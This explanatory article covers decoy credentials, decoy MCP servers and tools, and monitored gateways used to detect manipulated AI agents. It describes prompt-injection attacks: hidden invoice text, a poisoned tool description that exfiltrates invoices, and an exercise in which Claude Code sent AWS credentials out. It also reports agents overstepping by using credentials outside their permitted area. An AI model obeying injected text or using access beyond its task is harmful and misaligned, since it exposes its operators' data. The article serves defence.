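# Decoy credentials and monitored access paths as runtime protection for AI agents

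## What is a manipulated AI agent, and what is a decoy?

A decoy credential is a password, key or access token that nobody has a legitimate reason to use and that raises an alarm when someone tries it. Security teams have planted decoys among their real secrets for more than twenty years to catch intruders and prying staff. Some now plant them with AI agents in mind, because an agent that holds real accounts and keys can do damage without breaking into anything. A related measure, the monitored access path, is a route to tools or data on which the operator ties every request to an identity, records it and can block it. Both measures work at runtime, while the agent is carrying out its task, and neither relies on the model behaving as its developer trained it to.

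### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or an e-mail account. Definitions vary, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, but most include using tools on a user's behalf. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the person has to open the calendar, run the pipeline and send the e-mail.

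The model itself produces only text. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A program around the model, usually called the harness, reads the call, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another call or a final answer. So whatever a tool returns, whether the body of an e-mail or a row from a database, ends up in the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

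Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in 2024. Under MCP a server offers tools and a client, which is part of the agent's software, connects to it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lays down the sequence. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the server does the work and returns a result, which the client hands to the model. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one, although it also recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call. The standard has spread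 widely: the maintainers' release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main development kits. (Downloads are a loose measure, since automated builds fetch the same package again and again.)

An agent's authority comes from the credentials it uses. A database, for example, responds to an agent's request because the request carries a key, token or logged-in session that the database accepts. The agent either borrows the permissions of the person it is working for or uses its own account, issued by the organisation. In both cases, the receiving system checks that the credential is valid and covers the requested action, but it cannot check why the request was made.

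### Prompt injection and the valid credential

Suppose a company runs an accounts assistant, an agent with access to the accounts mailbox, a supplier database and the company's cloud storage. Each morning a clerk asks it to process the new invoices. It reads the email attachments, looks up each supplier, compares the bank details and files the document. One morning an invoice arrives in which someone has written, in white text on a white background, that the supplier's new verification procedure requires the processor to search the storage folders for passwords and access keys before booking the payment. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice, but the model receives the hidden text with the rest of the page. If the model follows it, the assistant will search for the company's credentials on behalf of whoever wrote the text.

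This is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The invoice is a case of *indirect* injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will find it. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions in. A successful injection produces a manipulated agent, which is an organisation's own agent that follows an attacker's instructions while holding its normal access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that injected text can also stay in an agent's memory and resurface in a later task, long after the original document has gone.

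In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why developers can't fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, the attack most security engineers compare it to. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the form's contents as a command. Developers can't build the same guarantee into a language model, because it predicts the next token (roughly, the next fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and at that level there is no difference between an instruction and a piece of data. Training models to favour the operator's instructions and marking outside text as data both lower the odds of a successful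 attack, but David C expects the risk to remain and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. "Confused deputy" is an older security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to make requests for it.

Authentication is useless here because the deputy already has the privileges it needs. In the accounts example, the storage service receives a request to list some folders, with the assistant's valid token attached, and the assistant is allowed to list folders. The mail server later receives a request to send a message, which the assistant is also allowed to do. Each check correctly finds that the request is authorized. Only the purpose of the requests has changed, and no server receives that information. David C therefore suggests estimating the risk by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

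Cutting back those tools helps up to a point. The Frontier Model Forum cites a practitioners' rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent becomes far more dangerous once it combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The accounts assistant has all three and could hardly process invoices without them, since invoices come from outsiders, supplier records are confidential, and suppliers expect replies. Tight containment isn't enough either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised the containment of its own agents after failures, including some through routes by which data was permitted to leave.

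### An attack through a tool description

The accounts assistant is a made-up example, but it closely resembles a finance agent in an attack Microsoft described in June 2026. The hidden instructions were in an MCP tool's description. The agent helps analysts with supplier invoices. It connects to a server with the approved supplier list, a mail connector, and a third-party server that checks bank details against an outside reference. The company's service owner approved the third-party server for production without a separate security review.

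The attack starts when a developer pushes an update to the third-party server. The update leaves the tool's name and the summary that users see unchanged, but adds an instruction, disguised as formatting guidance, to the description that the model reads. The instruction is to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the agent's next call, supposedly for a fraud check. MCP passes on changes to descriptions as they happen, so the new text takes effect at once unless the company requires changes to be approved again. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent fetches the invoices and includes the summary in an ordinary validation call, the server returns a plausible answer, and the attacker collects the summary. The tool was on the approved list, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call went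 to a permitted address. Microsoft warns that there may be no alert in a default configuration.

Microsoft's account is decent evidence that attackers use this technique, but it is no evidence of how often the technique succeeds. Microsoft attributes the technique to a disclosure by Invariant Labs in April 2025 and reports having seen it in 2026 against "a growing range of enterprise agents". It names no victim and gives no count, and the finance workflow appears to be an illustration rather than a real incident. Microsoft also sells the controls it recommends.

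This attack also shows a limit of decoys. The agent only reads invoices, which is its job, and calls a tool that it calls every day, so it would not have touched a fake cloud key in a neglected folder. In the accounts example, the hidden text directs the assistant to look for credentials, so it might find and use a decoy.

### From honeypots to decoys for agents

Long before AI agents existed, dishonest employees used valid access for the wrong purposes. One partial solution was to place something in their path that an honest employee would never need.

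Lance Spitzner, in *Honeypots* (2003), credits two authors with bringing the idea into computing. Cliff Stoll, in the book *The Cuckoo's Egg*, described planting invented files to track a German hacker. Bill Cheswick, in the paper "An Evening with Berferd", described luring an intruder into a mock system to study him, though he concluded that the exercise had not been worth the trouble. Such systems became known as honeypots. A honeypot is a computer or other resource whose only value lies in its unauthorised use. Fred Cohen's Deception Toolkit followed in 1997, and the Honeynet Project, a group that studied attackers with honeypots, followed in 1999.

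Setting up an entire fake computer is a lot of work for one alarm. In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros asked on a mailing list why decoys should be limited to computers when fake accounts and documents would also work, and he called these smaller decoys honeytokens. Spitzner (2003) forwarded his message to the honeypot community in *HoneyTokens*. Spitzner had written in the same discussion that an organisation's detection systems might raise 5,000 alerts a day, while a honeypot in the same place might raise five or ten. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound enough. Nobody should touch a decoy, so nearly every touch is worth investigating.

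Spitzner developed this idea in a July 2003 paper published by Symantec (2003). His best-known example is a hospital with thousands of patient records and hundreds of staff who may lawfully open some of them. Rules for who may see what are laborious to write and produce many false alarms. Instead, the hospital adds a record for a patient named John F. Kennedy, who does not exist. No one needs that record to treat a patient, so an employee who opens it is probably browsing. In another example, he plants an e-mail in the finance chief's mailbox with a login for a financial server. The server is a honeypot, and anyone who tries the login has been reading the chief's mail. Spitzner thought honeytokens were most useful against insiders, who know the systems and already have access, and a manipulated agent fits that description fairly well.

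The technique nonetheless remained uncommon. *Bring back the Honeypots* (2015), a conference talk by Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, attributed this to the honeypot's image as a research toy and the difficulty of selling a product that is silent when it works. That same year, Thinkst launched a free service, introduced in *Canarytokens.org*. A user gets a unique web address or hostname, leaves it somewhere tempting to an attacker, and receives a message if anything contacts it. The service now offers dozens of types of decoy, including cloud keys. Grafana Labs, a software company, had planted such keys among its secrets when an attacker stole them all. The attacker's tool tested the keys, and the resulting alert showed the company where the attacker had got in.

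Decoys aimed at AI agents came next. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed honeytokens designed to lure and expose attackers' language models. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser suggests adding a fake MCP server to an agent's configuration file, with a setting that stops the agent from connecting to it on its own.

A decoy here is any credential, file, tool, account or service that exists only to reveal whoever uses it. All these decoys rely on the premise that nobody with an approved task needs them. The accounts assistant, for example, needs the mailbox, the supplier database and one filing folder to process an invoice. The company puts a file containing a realistic administrator key in a different folder. No step of the job requires that key, so an attempt to log in with it is a warning sign, whatever the invoice contained and however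 harmless the model's output looked. The company does not have to recognise the attack text, which is hard to do with guardrails and output monitoring.

The premise concerns what a task *needs*, but agents often read more than they need. An assistant that searches all of cloud storage for a supplier's name may well open the decoy file with no attacker involved. Zeltser already finds that web addresses in documentation raise the most false alarms of any bait, because people click on them and indexing programs fetch every link. Reading a decoy, which means taking it into view, is therefore distinct from using it, which means presenting it or calling it to gain access. Use is a much better sign of manipulation, but it can come late. If the attacker's hidden instructions are to email them any keys found, the assistant only reads and forwards the decoy. The first login attempt then comes from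 the attacker, who already has the real keys from the same message. Even use does not prove malice. Spitzner acknowledged that a confused employee might trigger a honeytoken, and advised following up with other evidence.

### Whose agent, and whose purpose?

Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that decoys should work on agents at least as well as on people, since agents also have objectives and pursue them doggedly. Thinkst is a vendor, and its argument is about attacking agents, which intruders run against other people's systems. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* relays an example from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at roughly thirty institutions. The agent carried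 out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, so this agent was deceived too, but it was the intruders' agent from the start and held none of the victims' credentials until it obtained them.

An organisation's own agent can also go beyond its task without an attacker. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) observes that less human oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what the user wants. If the accounts assistant runs out of storage space while filing an invoice, it might come across an administrator key and use it to raise its own quota so that it can finish. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes similar conduct in Anthropic's tests, where an agent read a credential outside its permitted area and ran a command with it, having reasoned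 that the task allowed this.

*Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay on a personal site, argues that misbehaving agents, whatever the cause, all reach for resources that nobody directed them to use. This is largely right for the alarm itself, since a decoy key triggers the same alert whoever uses it. But the cause affects whether an agent tries the key at all. An attacker's agent is usually told to find credentials, so it has good reason to try a key it finds. An agent that oversteps on its own will try the key only if it seems to help with the job. What a manipulated agent does depends on the injected text, which may ask for something the agent does every day, as in Microsoft's example. A high catch rate against intruders' agents therefore doesn't show how well decoys would catch a company's own agents.

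## How does a decoy credential raise an alarm?

The decoy in the accounts assistant's cloud storage was a file containing a realistic administrator key. Suppose the storage runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the file holds an AWS access key. The key has two parts, an identifier and a secret, and any program with both can send requests to AWS as the user who owns them. Bourke and Grzelak, in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, explain why this kind of key makes good bait. Intruders want it because it may let them mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense. Such keys turn up in many places, from laptops to old chat messages, so one more looks normal. The owner can also easily remove all the key's permissions and monitor its use.

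### The life of one decoy key

The file is plain text, so the alarm depends on AWS's log of requests made with the key. The company therefore needs a key that AWS recognises, because an invented one would fail at login without appearing in the company's logs.

To make a decoy key, the company creates a user account that nobody works with, issues a key for it and denies the account every permission. SPACECRAB, a tool that Bourke and Grzelak built at the software company Atlassian, attaches a policy that denies every action on every resource. An explicit denial is safer than leaving the account without any policy. AWS refuses whatever nobody has allowed, but *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, a guide from the decoy vendor Tracebit, warns that a resource elsewhere can have its own policy that lets the account in unless the account is explicitly denied.

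AWS exempts one request, GetCallerIdentity, from such denials. It returns the account and user name behind a key, and thieves send it to find out whether a stolen key works. A decoy key passes this test, and the request appears in the log. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that TruffleHog, a program that finds and checks secrets, tested the company's stolen keys by sending this request. The decoy's user name should look ordinary, since anyone holding the key can look it up.

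Before planting the key, the company records its identifier, where it will go and who should respond if it triggers an alarm. SPACECRAB has "Location" and "Owner" fields for this. For decoys meant for agents, it would make sense to also record which agents can open the folder containing the key.

Tracebit warns against placing decoys where no intruder will ever look, or where they are so exposed that they raise alarms constantly. Decoys usually go in the AWS credentials file in a user's home directory, a file that some malware is built to steal. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests a backup copy of that file, or an extra profile named "backup" inside the real one. On an engineer's machine, the decoy should not be the default profile, because the engineer's own commands might then use it by accident. In the accounts example, the decoy file needs a name or contents that a search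 for passwords and access keys would match.

Bourke and Grzelak measured how much location matters by publishing decoy keys on two public websites, at half-hour intervals for about a week. On a code-hosting service, strangers used 82 per cent of the keys, each almost exactly 30 minutes after publication, which suggests automated scanning. On a site for sharing snippets of text, they tried only 9 per cent, 12 to 48 hours after publication. The percentages come from the open internet some years ago and don't carry over to an agent inside a company, but they show that a decoy's success can depend heavily on where it is placed.

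When someone uses the key, AWS refuses any request except GetCallerIdentity, so the intruder normally sees only an error message. AWS also records the attempt in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. CloudTrail delivers log files to a storage bucket, where SPACECRAB searches them for decoy identifiers. When it finds one, it sends an alert with the decoy's recorded location and owner, either by e-mail or by paging whoever is on call.

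Most of the delay comes from waiting for the log. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes after a request, but no guarantee. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* gives a range of 2 to 30 minutes. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of events in Tracebit's accounts and found an average of about two and a half minutes. Fewer than 1 event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, though the slowest took over sixteen hours. Busy accounts partly explain the low average. In a region with little activity, nearly every event took the full five minutes, and an account that exists only for decoys may well be quiet. Five minutes is short compared with the pace of a human intruder, but an agent can make many tool calls in that time.

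CloudTrail also misses some requests. It records file downloads from a storage bucket only if the customer has turned on "data events", the category for operations inside a resource, and it never records certain other requests, such as listing message queues. As a fallback for long-lived keys, AWS separately records the time, service and region of each key's last use. Short-lived keys, which expire within 36 hours, lack this record, but they make a theft easier to date. If one triggers an alarm, it was stolen within the past 36 hours, whereas a key planted two years ago could have been stolen at any time since then.

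### Why each location gets its own decoy

A typical alert includes the time, the IP address, the client software and the attempted action, according to GitGuardian's *Understand honeytoken events and trigger mechanism*. None of these shows where the thief found the key, because the thief may well try it from another machine, behind a service that hides the real address. Only the key itself can show where it was found, and only if it was stored in just one place. If a company puts the same key on 500 laptops, an alert shows that someone has broken into one of them, but not which one.

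Grafana Labs plants one decoy credential among the secrets that all its code repositories share, and others in individual repositories. The shared decoy reveals a break-in in any repository, and the others show which one the intruder got into.

If three AI agents share a storage folder, a unique decoy placed there identifies the folder but not which agent opened the file. To identify the agent, the company can put a different decoy in each agent's private workspace or check the storage log to see which agent opened the file. If a manipulated agent itself tries the key, the IP address also helps, since it belongs to the machine or network where the agent runs.

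### Alarms on reading and alarms on use

All the alarms described so far depend on someone trying the key. A decoy that is stolen but never used raises no alarm, as GitGuardian, a company that sells decoys, concedes in Help Net Security's *Product showcase*. GitGuardian's *Frequently asked questions* likewise says that the alert comes from a logged attempt to use the credential. The company's marketing is less careful in *Catch credential stealers on your endpoint fleet* (2026), which claims that malware exposes itself by reading the credentials file.

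A decoy can also raise an alarm when it is read, before anyone tries to use the credentials. Dynatrace, a monitoring company, demonstrates this with Koney, an open-source research tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in isolated units called containers. Koney writes a decoy AWS credentials file into each chosen container. A second program, Tetragon, monitors file access from inside the operating system's kernel. As soon as any process opens the decoy, Koney produces an alert with the container, the process and the exact command. In the demonstration, printing the file to the screen triggers the alert. The alert does not depend on the cloud provider's log, so it avoids that log's delay.

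Cloud storage allows a similar alarm without special software. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a service that sets up decoy storage buckets, database tables and stored secrets, and configures CloudTrail to report any interaction with them. The decoy is the resource itself, so anyone who tries to read it has to send AWS a request with their own credentials. This works rather well for detecting a manipulated agent, because the log entry identifies the account the agent used.

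Many harmless programs also read files, including backup tools, search indexers, and security scanners looking for exposed passwords. GitGuardian's scanner can trip the company's own decoys when it checks the secrets it finds, so it needs a special permission to recognise decoys first. AI agents open stray files too, and later experiments show how often. An alarm on use is stronger evidence but may come too late, so a company can combine both alarms by putting a live decoy key in a file that it monitors for reading. It can then look at what the agent is doing when the file is read, and assume a compromise if someone tries to log in with the key.

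### Honeywords and the odds of a hit

The chance that an intruder picks a decoy depends on how many decoys there are and whether they look real. Websites normally store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, but an attacker who steals the password file can recover many passwords by guessing. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing twenty passwords for each user, one real and nineteen false "honeywords". An attacker who recovers all twenty has to choose one to log in with. If all are equally plausible, a random pick will be a honeyword and set off the alarm 19 times in 20.

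The login server must not know which password is real, because an attacker who can copy the password file could copy that information too. Instead, a separate, better protected machine called the honeychecker stores only the position of each user's real password in the list, say 7. When someone logs in with one of the user's twenty listed passwords, the server sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises the alarm if the position isn't 7. An attacker who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets no passwords. One who breaks into both machines still has to crack the real passwords, so the site is no worse off than it would be without decoys.

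The figure of 19 in 20 depends on the false passwords being as believable as the real one. Juels and Rivest call a method of generating false passwords ε-flat if ε is an attacker's best chance of picking the real one. With twenty passwords, ε can't be lower than 1/20, and a method that reaches this is "perfectly flat". Changing the last few characters of the real password at random is often not perfectly flat, because people choose meaningful endings. An attacker who sees "flavors" beside "flavrbn" and "flavctz" will favor "flavors". Juels and Rivest therefore suggest that the system add a random three-digit ending to each new password.

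Even a poor method can be useful against an attacker who breaks into many accounts. Juels and Rivest note that a 25 per cent chance of catching each guess might be enough to reveal widespread abuse of a stolen file. If the guesses are independent, ten of them would set off at least one alarm about 94 per cent of the time.

A credential search differs from this in that the intruder finds a mixture of real and false credentials and may try several. Suppose there are N credentials, d of them decoys, and the intruder tries m, chosen at random without repeats. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(N, m) possible selections, and C(N − d, m) of them contain no decoy. The chance of hitting at least one decoy is therefore

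1 − C(N − d, m) / C(N, m)

If an agent tries 3 different credentials chosen at random from a set of 20, and 4 of the 20 are decoys, the chance that it tries at least one decoy is 1 − 560/1,140, or about 51 per cent. With honeywords, where 19 decoy passwords are stored alongside one real one, a single random try has a 95 per cent chance of hitting a decoy.

The 51 per cent includes late alarms. The intruder's first try hits a decoy only 20 per cent of the time. The other 31 percentage points are cases where the intruder uses one or two real credentials before hitting a decoy. Each extra decoy raises the chance of an alarm, but by less than the one before. With the same 16 real credentials and three tries, 8 decoys give about a 72 per cent chance, and reaching 90 per cent takes 18 decoys, more than the number of real credentials.

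The formula also assumes that the intruder chooses at random, which real intruders often don't. The Shai-Hulud malware, which GitGuardian describes in the product showcase, searched the entire disk and tested every credential it found, so a single working decoy would have raised an alarm. An intruder who prefers keys labelled "admin" will try a decoy with that label more often than the formula predicts. One who recognises decoys will never try any, and later experiments show that some AI agents do ignore them. For an organisation's own agent, m itself is the harder thing to estimate. In Microsoft's invoice attack m is zero, so the number of decoys makes no difference.

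### Decoys that fit the organisation

Adding more decoys doesn't help if an intruder can tell them from real credentials. Weinberg argues in *PHANTOM* (May 2026) that a lack of local detail is what usually gives decoys away. A generic decoy might contain a placeholder web address such as example.com and a user called "admin", while a real key at a payments company appears alongside the names of that company's services.

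PHANTOM starts from a profile of the organisation, which includes its web domain, services, databases, cloud region and teams. It fills in a template for each of eight kinds of credential, taking every named field from the profile. For a fictitious payments firm with the domain payflow.io, the decoy AWS key has a production label, the right region and a user name built from "payflow" and one of the firm's services. The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it works on a network without internet access.

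Weinberg generated 32 decoys with PHANTOM (eight kinds for each of four invented organisations) and 32 with generic templates. He scored each from 0 to 1 for believability, a weighted average of correct format, fit with the organisation, realistic randomness and acceptance by human reviewers. PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778 and the template decoys 0.576. The two methods produced correctly formatted credentials about equally often, and the largest measured difference was in fit with the organisation, at 0.705 against 0.396. He also tested the decoys against three simulated scanners that try to detect them. On a scale where 1 means that no scanner flags the decoy, PHANTOM scored 0.870 and the templates 0.609.

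These results are much weaker evidence than they look. No people took part, and the "human acceptance" that the paper reports rising from 6.2 to 100 per cent is the share of decoys whose believability score reached 0.65. The rule that measures fit rewards the organisation's own terms, which PHANTOM inserts, and penalises generic strings, which PHANTOM removes. One of the simulated scanners looks for the same generic strings, and another looks for a lack of local terms. The experiment therefore confirms that PHANTOM works as designed. It didn't test whether an intruder or an AI agent would be more likely to try PHANTOM's decoys.

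PHANTOM writes only the text of a decoy, but the alarm needs a real key or some other form of monitoring. Its AWS identifiers have 17 characters after the opening letters AKIA, whereas Amazon's have 16, and the paper's format check uses the same wrong length. Research published in October 2023 showed how anyone can work out from a key's identifier which AWS account issued it, without contacting AWS. Tracebit advises companies to issue decoys from an account of their own, because an intruder can compare the account number with those of other keys nearby or with lists of known decoy accounts. TruffleHog recognises Thinkst's free decoys in advance, which is one reason Grafana Labs moved to the paid version. It would be sensible to have PHANTOM write the surrounding text and to put a real but powerless key in the middle.

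### Keeping decoys in place

A single decoy takes a few minutes to plant, but a company with thousands of laptops and servers has to keep planting them, because staff join and leave, technicians wipe machines, and people delete files that look unneeded. GitGuardian argues in the showcase that a decoy that disappears unnoticed after three months is worse than none, because the security team still believes it has protection.

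GitGuardian's service for developers' machines, launched in mid-2026, shows what the upkeep involves. GitGuardian's *Protect endpoints with Honeytokens* describes a program called ggshield, which device-management software runs on each machine at regular intervals. On each run, ggshield gets the list of decoys the machine should have from GitGuardian's server. It writes any that are missing, refreshes those that exist and deletes those the security team has revoked, without changing the developer's real credentials. Running it twice does no harm. A dashboard shows the share of machines with a decoy and when each machine last checked in. A machine that has stopped checking in may have lost its decoy or may still hold one that the team has revoked.

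GitGuardian's service plants two kinds of decoy, an AWS key and a login file for a Kubernetes cluster. No cloud provider logs attempts to use the login file, so GitGuardian has to run a server at the address in the file to receive each attempt and match it to a customer and a machine. Every new kind of decoy credential likewise needs a system to detect its use. GitGuardian's documentation describes this setup but gives no figures for how many thefts the service has caught or missed.

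Coding agents often run on developers' machines and can often read the same credential files as the developer. An agent that runs on a server needs a different method. Koney places decoys in containers, which may exist for only a few minutes. The company writes a policy that describes the decoy and which containers should have it, and Koney adds the decoy to every new container that matches. When the company changes or deletes the policy, Koney updates or removes the decoys.

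A decoy also needs replacing once it has fired. Grafana Labs keeps the old key on record, since an attacker may reuse or sell it, and plants a new one under a different name. GitGuardian stops accepting events for a decoy after 100 unresolved ones, which can happen when an internal tool calls it regularly, so a later theft could go unnoticed. Exempting the tool's IP address avoids this, but an intruder working from that address can then use the decoy without setting off an alert. This matters for agents because a manipulated agent sends its requests from the same address as it did before the attack. Grafana Labs also advises setting off a few decoys on purpose after planting them, to check that the alert reaches someone who knows what to do with it.

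## How are decoy tools and monitored access paths built into an agent's surroundings?

A decoy AWS key works on anyone who steals it, whether a person, malware or an AI agent. Agents also look in places that people rarely do, such as configuration files and lists of tools, so some decoys now go there.

### A decoy server in the configuration file

An agent's software finds its MCP servers through a configuration file, often named mcp.json, that lists each server's name and address. In June 2026, Thinkst added a decoy entry for this file to its free service. According to Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!*, the user supplies an e-mail address and a note of where the file will go. The service then generates an entry for a server named "cloud-auth-broker", with a credential unique to that decoy. The user can save the entry as a new file or copy it into an existing one.

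The address leads to a working MCP server that Thinkst runs. Its tools appear to give out credentials for other systems. One is named fetch_kubeconfig, as if it returned a login file for a Kubernetes cluster. The user chooses whether any connection triggers an alert or only a tool call does. The alert contains the client's IP address, its MCP request, the name of any tool it called and the user's note about the location.

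The right setting depends on whether the company already uses MCP. If it doesn't, nothing should connect, and an alert on connection gives early warning that an agent has looked through the folder. If it does, the agent's software may connect to every server in the file at startup, before the model has chosen anything. Thinkst therefore recommends that these companies use the tool-call setting and add the entry without enabling it.

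Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes a decoy server, a short program hosted on Cloudflare, that sends separate alerts when a client connects, requests the tool list and calls a tool. His own agent reads the same configuration file that an intruder would, so it would set off the first two alerts in every session. In Claude Code, he prevents this by adding the decoy's name to a list of disabled servers. He treats a request for the tool list as a sign that someone is exploring, and a tool call as a sign of intent, because its arguments show what the caller wanted. In his sample alert, the caller has asked a fake production database for users with "admin" in their email addresses.

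When a caller asks Zeltser's server for a secret, the server returns a fake AWS key. Zeltser suggests replacing it with a live decoy key, which would trigger a second alarm if anyone used it. The server answers any other tool call with "Access denied. Incident logged.", which resembles a real security control.

Disabling the entry stops the false alarms, but it also hides the decoy tools from the company's own agent. A manipulated accounts assistant could find the server only by opening the configuration file, and could reach it only by some other means, such as a shell command. Thinkst demonstrated that this can happen. In a Visual Studio Code chat where company policy had switched MCP off, the agent read the file, wrote its own web requests to list the decoy's tools and called one when asked. A person had prompted the agent, so the demonstration doesn't show how often an agent would do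 this unprompted. A disabled entry is mainly useful against intruders and against agents that can run commands. (AWS has run a decoy MCP server too.)

### Decoy tools beside the real ones

A company that wants to detect when its own agent has been manipulated can keep decoy tools available to it at all times. *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots*, a post from the open-source honeypot project Beelzebub, describes an agent with real tools for looking up users and searching audit logs, alongside two decoys named "user-account-manager" and "system-log". The model receives the descriptions of all the tools, including the decoys. Beelzebub records any call to a decoy and sends an alert to the security team's dashboard.

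Each decoy consists of a name, a description, a list of arguments and a fixed reply. The sample account manager has options to show a user's details, reset a password or deactivate an account. Whichever the agent chooses, it gets the same message, which reports success and includes an administrator's e-mail address. That may keep an attacker from noticing the trap, but with a company's own agent, an error message like Zeltser's would be safer. If a harmless agent called the decoy by mistake and got the success message, it might tell an employee that it had reset a password when nothing had changed.

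Beelzebub claims that false alarms are few because no legitimate task calls a decoy. Its own sample makes this doubtful. The decoy "system-log" has the description "Tool for querying system logs", and the agent also has a real tool for searching audit logs. The model could reasonably pick either one to answer an ordinary question about logs. Beelzebub gives no measurements.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a stronger claim for prompt-shield, an open-source package with five decoy tool names, including admin_shell and system_key_dump. The claim is that every call to a decoy is a real attack (100 per cent precision), because no harmless request leads to those names. This is based on the package's design and assumes that models never choose the wrong tool. The paper also counts every call as indirect prompt injection, although an agent that oversteps on its own might well try admin_shell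 to get past an obstacle.

A better decoy for the accounts assistant would offer a function that invoice work never involves, such as reading secrets from a vault. Zeltser advises choosing names that sound like the company's internal services. He uses secrets_vault_read, and thinks a generic name such as "query" looks like bait. This may involve a trade-off, because a decoy that more closely resembles the real tools is also easier to call by accident.

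Decoys can also be skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Acalvio's *Breaking AI-Attack Automation in the Generative AI Era*, a white paper from a company that sells decoys, describes "Honeyskills", first developed for the OpenClaw agent framework. Acalvio says a Honeyskill triggers an alert when a hijacked or misaligned agent tries to run it. The organisation's own agent can see these decoys too, because Acalvio puts them among the agent's other capabilities.

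### Decoy routes and HoneyPaths

Many agents reach data through an API, the interface that a web service offers to other programs. Each function has its own address, called a route. The supplier database might have one route for looking up a single supplier, and the company could add a decoy route that appears to export every supplier's record. Acalvio's *How to secure AI agents* (2026) recommends placing decoy routes alongside production services. The web server can log each request to the decoy and the credential sent with it, which can identify the agent.

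The company's own agent can see the route if the tool descriptions or the API's manual list it. A manipulated agent may then try it, but so may a harmless agent that misunderstands the manual. If nothing lists the route, only a caller that guesses addresses will find it.

A decoy hostname is easier to set up. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests putting one in a configuration file as the address of a fake internal API, where any agent that can read the file can see it. The alarm goes off when a program looks up the hostname, which happens before it sends any request, so the record contains no tool name or arguments. The lookup also often comes from the company's name server instead of the agent's own machine.

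Decoys can also form a chain in which each one points to the next. Acalvio sells a version called HoneyPaths, which it defines as deceptive routes that guide attackers toward controlled environments. Acalvio claims in a white paper that the routes keep changing, so an intruder can't rely on an earlier map, but it doesn't explain how they change. Thinkst describes a simpler version that starts with a text file on a file share or internal wiki. The file describes a decoy service as if it were real, and Thinkst claims that agents that find the file tend to investigate the service.

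For the accounts assistant, the first clue could be a note in cloud storage that mentions an administration console for payments. The console is a decoy and contains a decoy key. The company can record each time the note is opened, the console is visited or the key is used. All three in order are less likely to be an accident than one alone. Opening the note or visiting the console is weak evidence, because the company's own agent can see the note and assistants often follow links in internal documents. An attempt to log in to the console would be more worrying.

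A decoy chain, like any decoy, works only if the attack leads the agent to it. In Acalvio's *AI Agent Security Risks When Agents Are Manipulated* (2026), a PDF with hidden instructions directs a customer-support agent to fetch customer records from an internal API, which the agent has permission to do. Acalvio argues that a decoy API or HoneyPath would provide stronger evidence of misuse, but the theft in its example requires only the real API. Acalvio also concedes that decoys can't intercept every malicious path. The results it cites, including alerts that were all genuine, come from a Navy exercise, which it acknowledges was not a production deployment of AI agents.

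### A gateway to the real systems

Decoys cover only places the agent has no legitimate reason to access. For the systems it does need, the company can use a monitored access path. This path usually includes a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks and records each request and can refuse it.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running a gateway outside the agent's isolated environment. The agent sends a request without credentials. The gateway checks the destination against a list of permitted ones, adds the real credential, forwards the request and logs it. The agent receives the response without ever seeing the credential. An attacker who manipulates the agent can still misuse its access while it runs, but can't make it email the company's real credentials to an outside address.

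Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt included instructions, mixed in with ordinary set-up steps, to read the AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have helped, because the instructions came from the user and contained nothing a classifier would flag as abnormal.

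The agent must have no way around the gateway. In one of Anthropic's recommended set-ups, the agent's container has no network connection, only a local socket that leads to the gateway. Configuring programs to use the gateway isn't enough, since some don't follow the setting and connect directly.

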